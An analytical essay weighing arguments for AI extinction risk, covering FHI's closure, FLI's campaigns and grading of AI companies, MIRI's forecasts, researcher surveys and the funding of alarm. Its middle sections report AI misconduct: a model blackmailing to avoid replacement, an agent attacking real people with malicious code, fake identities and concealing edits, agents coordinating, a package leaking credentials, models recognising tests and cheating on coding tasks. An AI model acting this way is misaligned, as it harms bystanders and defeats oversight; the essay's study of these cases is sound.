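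One of the best-known attacks came from Müller, a former colleague who had run several of FHI's conferences and co-written the survey with Bostrom. In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2022), he and Michael Cannon argued that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine needs general intelligence to become superior to us in every field, and that includes the ability to reflect on its goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower kind, skill at finding means to a fixed end. A machine with general intelligence might see that its goal is foolish.

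It might, but people can fully understand a moral argument and remain unmoved by it. Bostrom needs only to show that a machine could do the same. Müller and Cannon have a stronger case if they mean that he hasn't shown this to be the likely result.

In "Instrumental divergence" (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the claim about instrumental convergence. He asked which choices an agent with random desires would tend to favour. He found some bias towards keeping its desires intact, leaving less to chance and having more options later, but not towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that this supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. However, companies don't pick an AI's goals at random, so the result leaves open what their training produces.

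In "Against the singularity hypothesis", David Thorstad argues against the idea that an AI improving itself would quickly surpass humans, because improvements usually get harder to find as a field matures. By one estimate he uses, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If he is right, people would have longer to notice problems, but the AI's goals could still be wrong.

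FHI itself published a long dissent, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that most uses of advanced AI don't require a single agent with goals, and that companies were more likely to build many specialised services. Bostrom ran FHI, so its decision to publish this counts against the idea that the institute existed only to promote his views. The critics found claims in the book that were definite enough to challenge premise by premise, so it passes Moberger's test for obscurantism. They also showed that its conclusion is much less secure than many of its admirers assume.

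### Why Oxford closed FHI

Oxford has never described the closure as a verdict on FHI's scholarship, though critics sometimes treat it as one. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected others at Oxford to carry on the work. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that his 1996 email had nothing to do with the closure. An investigation of the email found in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

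The quarrels that Ough describes are mostly small and administrative. FHI staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI bought a guest a SIM card, forgot to cancel it, and left the faculty paying the bill. FHI had its own grievances. Getting one small grant into its account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it, and FHI never received the money it was offered to extend its Covid-19 forecasting because the paperwork was too hard. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the university took it badly.

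Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics and made serious missteps in dealing with the rest of Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before relations with the university.

The quality of FHI's research may still have contributed to its closure, though nobody said so. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional way, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This is hearsay and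 inference, and the faculty's chairman declined to be interviewed. Ough's magazine also takes money from FHI's largest donor. But FHI had put less pressure on its staff to publish in traditional ways as its funding grew, and traditional publications would have been its best answer to professors who doubted its work.

### FLI's grants and principles

FLI's first big project was a conventional grant competition. In 2015 it used Musk's gift and money from Open Philanthropy to fund research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and FLI gave about $7 million to 37 projects.

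Most of the recipients held ordinary university posts. They included Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, Percy Liang at Stanford and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, all prominent in mainstream AI. The subjects ranged from machines that can explain their decisions to the control of autonomous weapons. MIRI received $250,000, under 4% of the total. FHI received roughly a quarter, while Bostrom sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. The review process may have handled that conflict properly, but such overlap makes outsiders suspicious. A second round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten projects.

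In January 2017 FLI brought researchers and executives to Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. It kept only the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The threshold produced principles that both Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun could sign, but it also removed any that would have required a large sacrifice from signatories. FLI still describes itself on its home page as best known for these principles, but they were not binding, and companies kept racing to develop AI.

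### What one may ask of a campaign

The charge of being "pseudo-intellectual" doesn't fit petitions well. Moberger describes pseudoscience and pseudophilosophy as careless thinking presented as scholarship, and petitions aren't usually presented that way. Campaigners may leave out the other side's best arguments, as barristers do, but if they rely on the authority of research, they should report it correctly. Their factual claims should also be accurate and the signatures real.

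FLI's 2023 pause letter did badly on the first two. It said that extensive research had shown that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. That paper warns that language models absorb prejudice, consume a lot of energy and mislead people with fluent text, which it says should not be mistaken for understanding. Bender objected that the risks described in the paper had never been about AI becoming too powerful, and Mitchell told Reuters that the letter favoured the priorities of FLI's supporters over harms already under way. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said that AI didn't need human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse.

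Max Tegmark replied that citing someone implied only that they supported that particular sentence, not the whole letter. But Bender was disputing that sentence. FLI could have avoided the dispute, without weakening the case for a pause, by citing the paper for its actual claim that present language models do harm.

The list of signatories was worse. The letter first appeared with the names of Xi Jinping and OpenAI's Sam Altman, neither of whom had signed, and LeCun had to deny that he had. Pranksters had filled in an online form, and FLI had published names without checking them properly. It then removed the false ones and held back new signatures until staff could verify them. There is no evidence that FLI forged anything, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. But the letter drew public attention mainly because of its eminent signatories, so FLI should have checked those names first.

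FLI's statement of October 2025 was harder to fault on accuracy because it claimed so little. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry all signed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, since it leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists and how a regulator would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. A short statement can leave those details to legislators, but then its many signatures show agreement on an aim rather than on any particular law.

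*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an FLI press release, calls FLI the "oldest and largest AI think tank". MIRI is fourteen years older than FLI, and FHI was nine years older. The claim could be true if "think tank" were defined narrowly enough to exclude both, but a reader would not guess that definition.

### Grading the AI companies

FLI's most scholarly product is its report card on AI companies. *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) reports that six companies received grades in December 2024. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), covers nine. FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire that companies may answer. Seven outside volunteer experts then give letter grades in six areas and briefly explain them.

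The scores below are from July 2026. FLI converts them to letters on the American scale, where a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3, and rounds down. The third column shows the grades if FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead.

| Company | Score | Grade | Nearest grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
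| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

FLI rounds grades down, which is a legitimate convention, and it states its grade boundaries. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and leave one company failing instead of three. No company did better than a C+, but that result depended on Anthropic falling 0.04 points short of a higher grade. The ranking and the large gap between the top and the bottom are the same either way.

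The scores in FLI's AI Safety Index don't certify how safely any model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company discloses, so a secretive company will do badly even if its models are harmless, and a company can gain marks by publishing plans. Reviewers also criticised companies for seeking military work, which many people would regard as a political question. These are defensible things to grade, but "safety" describes the total only loosely.

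FLI calls the index impartial, but it campaigns for strict rules on AI, and low marks help its case. It says openly that it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. Russell, one of the seven reviewers, received a grant from FLI in 2015 and signed its pause letter. He is also among the most respected people in the field, and the panel includes academics from the United States, Canada, Britain and China. Publishing the evidence beside the grades is a better safeguard than finding seven experts with no opinions, because companies can then point out mistakes.

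The graded companies have said little in public. The American Bazaar reported that, after an earlier edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models became more capable, while xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither company disputed a grade in its reply. Tegmark was also careless when he told NBC News that the "only reason" for so many low marks was that AI had fewer regulations than sandwiches. In the winter 2025 edition, xAI had a D and Anthropic a C+, although both were American companies subject to the same federal law.

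The index is most useful where readers can check it against the companies' own words. Its latest edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Axios put this finding in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and anyone can verify it by comparing the old policies with the new ones. The same summary contains a slip. It says that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, when the best mark in its own table is a D+. Somebody should have caught this in a two-page document that criticizes companies for carelessness, but the error made the companies look slightly better than the reviewers had judged them, so it didn't serve FLI's cause.

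## Can the extinction warnings be tested, and how have they fared?

Anyone can check FLI's grades against what the companies have published. MIRI's main warning is harder to check, because it can't be disproved until someone builds a superintelligence, and if it is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat Graunt's calculation, but no such records exist for "P(doom)", the rationalists' half-joking name for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.

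### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that MIRI's method is closer to theology than to science. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, but it gave people a craving for ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies may similarly train an AI to be helpful and end up with one that wants something else, and that nobody will find out what it wants until it is powerful enough to get it.

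Barnett and colleagues think such a theory should predict something about the AI systems people already use. Every day, millions of people give these systems tasks that never came up in training. If the systems had alien goals, somebody should have caught one plotting to kill everyone by now, and hardly anyone claims to have. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to talk that way whatever goals the chatbots have. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without some sign of murderous intent.

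The book's online supplement does list real misbehaviour, including cheating on coding tasks by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues object that these vices are rare and very human, which suggests human drives more than alien ones. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like raising a child where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, and the child will almost certainly grow up to agree.

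All three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise doing people's jobs. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy, so the halt MIRI wants would ruin the company. They open their essay by mentioning critics who say their work will destroy the world. Their word should be treated with the same caution as any interested party's, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

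### Arguing for something that can happen only once

People can have evidence about an event without precedent, so the charge is too strong if it means that they can't. There has never been an all-out nuclear war, but physicists have measured what one bomb does and can count the bombs. A forecast of extinction could rest on similar evidence about its parts. But an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike in ten years can also say where it will be next month. If MIRI has a good theory of how AI goes wrong, it should likewise be able to predict something about the years before the disaster.

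MIRI's defenders have a fair answer to part of this. Many optimists also expect AI systems to become more capable and independent while mostly behaving well, so the two sides predict much the same thing for the next few years, and that outcome would not be evidence for either. But people whose view is this hard to test should be unsure of it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. It is reasonable to hold a view that is hard to test, but much less reasonable to be that confident in it.

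The point about human vices isn't very reassuring either. Barnett and colleagues mention that Hitler was a real person to show that Grok's antisemitism wasn't alien, but few people would be comforted by a superintelligence with Hitler's vices just because those vices were human. To be dangerous, an AI needs only goals that conflict with other people's interests, and humans often have such goals.

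In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that plans and acts on its own at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% |
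| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This goes on until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised the total to more than 10%. Yudkowsky distrusts such estimates because people who divide an event into many steps tend to underestimate the probability of each. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver identified six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to under 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's warning is a good one, but the table still helps because it shows which steps evidence from present models can inform.

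### How fast ability has grown

The premise about AI's abilities has held up best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. If the doubling time were four months, tasks would become eight times as long in a year.

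The book tells the story of an imaginary AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics when Kraus reviewed the book in December 2025. People using AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, fourteen months after the book came out. In the story, Sable goes on to kill everyone, which shows that much of the story depends on something besides ability.

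### Blackmail in a made-up office

Evidence that models break rules under pressure used to come mostly from contrived tests. In May 2025 Anthropic described one in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on abilities and safety that it published with the model. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new AI shared its values.

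The testers had written the story so that the model had few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. A sceptic could fairly say that a system trained on many novels had recognised the plot and continued it. The figure shows that the model would produce blackmail in a situation built to invite it, but it is very little evidence of how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

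### The attack of July 2026

A year later, an incident at AISI was harder to dismiss because it had real victims. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing seven models on exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at their best.

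They ran the exercise 122 times, and in ten runs an agent went beyond it and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found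 no resulting harm.

AISI also listed its own mistakes. Some instructions were faulty, which gave the agents reason to think no permitted solution existed. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 overstepped even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Did the model think it was a game?

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" in its written reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed that, the incident would be explained by a confused model and a badly labelled test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

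When a model on a long task has more notes than it can hold, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, inserted statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would hurt anyone.

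After about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 statements, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it outright, in capital letters, not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but even the lowest rate in that range would be a bad result after such an explicit instruction.

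When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the target was fake. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was to finish the task.

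This incident supports two of the book's claims. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want", and Mythos 5 pursued success well past the limits that Anthropic had meant to teach it. They also wrote that a model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it will do, and a tester who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would have been reassured. But the incident doesn't support their claim that the goals will be alien, because a contractor desperate to meet a deadline might talk himself into something similar.

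### Is it getting better?

Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing a version, finding its faults and fixing them in the next. That expectation can also be tested. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
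|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

OpenAI's models got worse as they became more capable. Anthropic's got much worse and then much better, which looks like the kind of repair Barnett and colleagues had in mind. But the newer Anthropic models were also far more likely to mention that their alignment might be being tested. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of its runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

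GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting back were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. The models that gave up before attacking gave different reasons. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5's 1%.

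Bostrom had warned years earlier that good behaviour in tests might not last, as had Garrabrant and others in the paper on deceptive alignment, so it is wrong to say that this school never predicted anything. But they predicted a system that hides its own aims until it is strong. A model that notices a fake website and says so in its reasoning has met one condition for that, but these tests show no sign that it was hiding anything.

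### Four more incidents

Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems during Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, involving four models and seven runs. In each incident, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first said the incidents happened because its models believed they were in a simulation. After running experiments much like AISI's, it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. One type of monitor that reads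 a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the reasoning.

The other results were milder. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, although in most reruns it kept going. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often once it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no goal in any of the runs beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it has given METR access to the transcripts to investigate independently.

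### From malicious code to extinction

These results bear on Carlsmith's third step and a little on his fourth. They show that a leading company could train, test and release a model without knowing that it would attack strangers to finish an exercise. They can't establish that an AI will try to take over the world, and they provide little evidence about whether it could, though Mythos 5 failed to get its code past one careful volunteer.

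Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that ordinary precautions would have stopped Sable at many points in its story. Companies could guard the files that make up a model, laboratories could check who orders dangerous biological materials, and cheaper AI systems could read everything a more capable one writes. Nobody in the story suspects a rogue AI, even when Sable releases a plague. In reality, AISI's security staff noticed odd internet traffic, stopped every run within an hour and published a report a week later, though nobody stopped building bigger models because of the incident.

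Yudkowsky and Soares reply that precautions that work on weak systems may not work on the first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that humanity gets only one try with that system. Barnett and colleagues think there is no such sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world, and say AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can learn from failures.

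In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms defends the claim that there will be only one try by comparing it to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers might have years of relevant experience with spacecraft and still get only one chance. He accepts that studying weaker AI is useful and that going slowly would help. This position is more modest than the claim that present research is worthless, and easier to defend. It leaves open how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Some systems behave differently when they detect a possible test, which is a reason to expect less to carry over, but nobody can measure how much less.

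### Forecasts that missed

Yudkowsky's early predictions about dates were bad. Ben Garfinkel, a former FHI researcher, collected several of them in 2022. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own institute's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was young, but these predictions follow the same pattern as his later views, in which a technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone unless a small group builds it first.

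*More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 review of the book, raised a more recent failure. Collier is not a hostile outsider: she worries about superintelligence too, and edits the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI. For years Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks had much of a future, a mistake he has admitted. Around 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's mind by hand, he argued that its values would warp as it rewrote itself. He now reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that an AI's values go wrong because engineers grow it and can't see inside. Collier concludes that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence".

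Someone who was wrong about how people would build AI, but whose conclusion didn't change, should explain why, even though the same disaster may be possible in several ways. Collier thinks the missing explanation is a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, which earlier MIRI writings relied on and the book hardly mentions. Harms replies that the book doesn't need such a leap, and that Sable, the AI in its story, can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. That is a fair description of the plot, but without a leap people have more time to notice trouble, and it is harder to be nearly certain that nobody will use that time.

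Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier counted this as a failure because models had already spent years in between. The prediction still counts as wrong, though by late 2026 those years look short in mathematics, and a forecaster who had expected the change to take half a century was more wrong.

Some of Yudkowsky's later forecasts did better than his rivals'. In 2021 he put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, who was the most optimistic about MIRI of Open Philanthropy's advisers, put it at about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Given these forecasts, the result favours Yudkowsky's view of the pace of AI over Christiano's by two to one. That is modest evidence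 about the pace of AI, and it is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

Sceptics have made wrong predictions too. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting politics and economics, gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. Everyone in this debate who has made enough predictions has got some badly wrong, and lately those who expected slow progress have done so more often.

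### What AI researchers say

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers. They wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and about 15% of them (2,778) answered. Different respondents got different questions about the worst outcome.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
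| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question got the highest answer, but it should have been no higher than the others, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause the disaster. Respondents also expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation 69 years later, in 2116. People who had thought hard about these numbers would not have answered like that, so the medians are best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

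The low response rate is a smaller problem than it looks. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. Suppose that everyone who ignored the survey thought the danger was zero. Then the share of all the researchers contacted who put it at 10% or more would be at least:

0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

That would still be many people sharing a worry that critics attribute to one community in Berkeley. The survey was not independent of that community, since Grace's group began as a MIRI project and Open Philanthropy paid for the work. But most respondents didn't work for MIRI or Open Philanthropy, and half of them gave answers far below MIRI's. Open Philanthropy also funded the 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so the surveys it funded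 have not produced only frightening numbers.

### Hinton, Bengio and a report for governments

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Both used to think human-level AI was far off, and both said publicly in 2023 that they had changed their minds. Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely, and in late 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He had built his career on neural networks and had nothing obvious to gain by warning that they might be disastrous.

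Bengio now has a financial tie to the field, which makes him a less independent witness. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI, with backing from FLI, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others. That money can't explain why he changed his mind, because he did so two years earlier. LeCun, who won the same prize and has much the same knowledge, still thinks Hinton and Bengio are wrong.

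Bengio also chaired the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. The report found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely, it said, about how likely such an escape was. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use. The report is the nearest thing to an official consensus, and it supports taking the danger seriously but falls far short of MIRI's view that everyone will die by default.

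Much of the AI safety field would say the same. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI, while he was making grants in the field, why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused. Hinton, the surveys and the international report support MIRI's worry but not its certainty.

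### Sceptics who take AI seriously

The sceptics have changed as well, and fewer of them now say that AI can't do much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative. Unlike the doomers and many AI executives, they think the slowness of people and organisations to change will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on what the models can do. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

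Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the basis for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected that utopians and pessimists alike treat it as something like a separate species. In the harsher *AI as Social Technology* (2026), from the same institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vernor Vinge's, and call it a scandal that the dream still shapes discussion. They may well be right about where the idea came from, but its origin is not evidence about whether it is true.

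The argument about slow institutions is better because it gives a reason to expect time for corrections. It works well for harms that depend on a hospital or a bank deciding to adopt AI, but less well for an agent that registers its own accounts and approaches strangers directly, as Mythos 5 did. Yet a human reviewer stopped Mythos 5 by reading the code before accepting it, which is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want more of. AISI judged that the margin had been narrow in several cases and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

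## Who gains when the warnings spread?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Researchers more senior than Coxon had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September the public had turned against data centres. People may also have found the warning more plausible because they kept hearing it, which economists call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

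Attention on that scale is worth money and votes. Some critics say AI safety groups paid for the alarm, and others say AI companies profit from it. The safety groups reply that the industry pays many of their critics.

### Paid videos

Safety groups do pay people to spread the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, which reprints Washington Post reporting from April 2026, describes how ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays YouTube creators to make videos about the danger. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

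The blog fromjason.xyz objects that ControlAI funded Green's video and that Green recommended ControlAI to his viewers at the end. Sponsors usually buy a minute of advertising in a video the creator would have made anyway. When the sponsor's cause is the subject of the whole video, viewers can't easily tell where the advertising stops, even if they know who paid. The money didn't buy Green's agreement, though. He told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

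The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and held its closing event in Berkeley. During those weeks, 60% of what they posted had to be about AI's effects on society. The rule doesn't require any particular conclusion, and a video about automation at work would satisfy it. But organisers can still influence the conclusions by choosing the fellows and the speakers.

FLI pays for videos too, through a "digital media accelerator" it launched in 2025. The accelerator had funded 30 projects by the time of the Post's report. Its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That is less than 3% of what FLI spent in 2025 and much less than the $5.8 million it spent on marketing and communications. The Post does not name MIRI as a payer, but sympathetic groups have helped MIRI. For example, 80,000 Hours made a video about Yudkowsky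 and Soares's book for its own YouTube channel.

US rules require influencers to disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product. It is less clear how far those rules cover a video about a cause, so viewers depend a good deal on YouTube's labels and the creator's honesty. The Post did not report individual creators' fees, so it is hard to judge how tempting the offers were.

Donors reward alarm, and so do audiences, whether or not anyone funded the work. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

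The campaign had changed few minds by the spring. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. This supports Adelstein's reply to Sacks that most people's fears about AI are not the ones the billionaires fund.

### Money in the midterms

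Far more money went into the US elections of November 2026, most of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Anthropic has given $40 million to the non-profit arm of a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

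The figures below come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which adds up federal filings on outside spending through 11 November.

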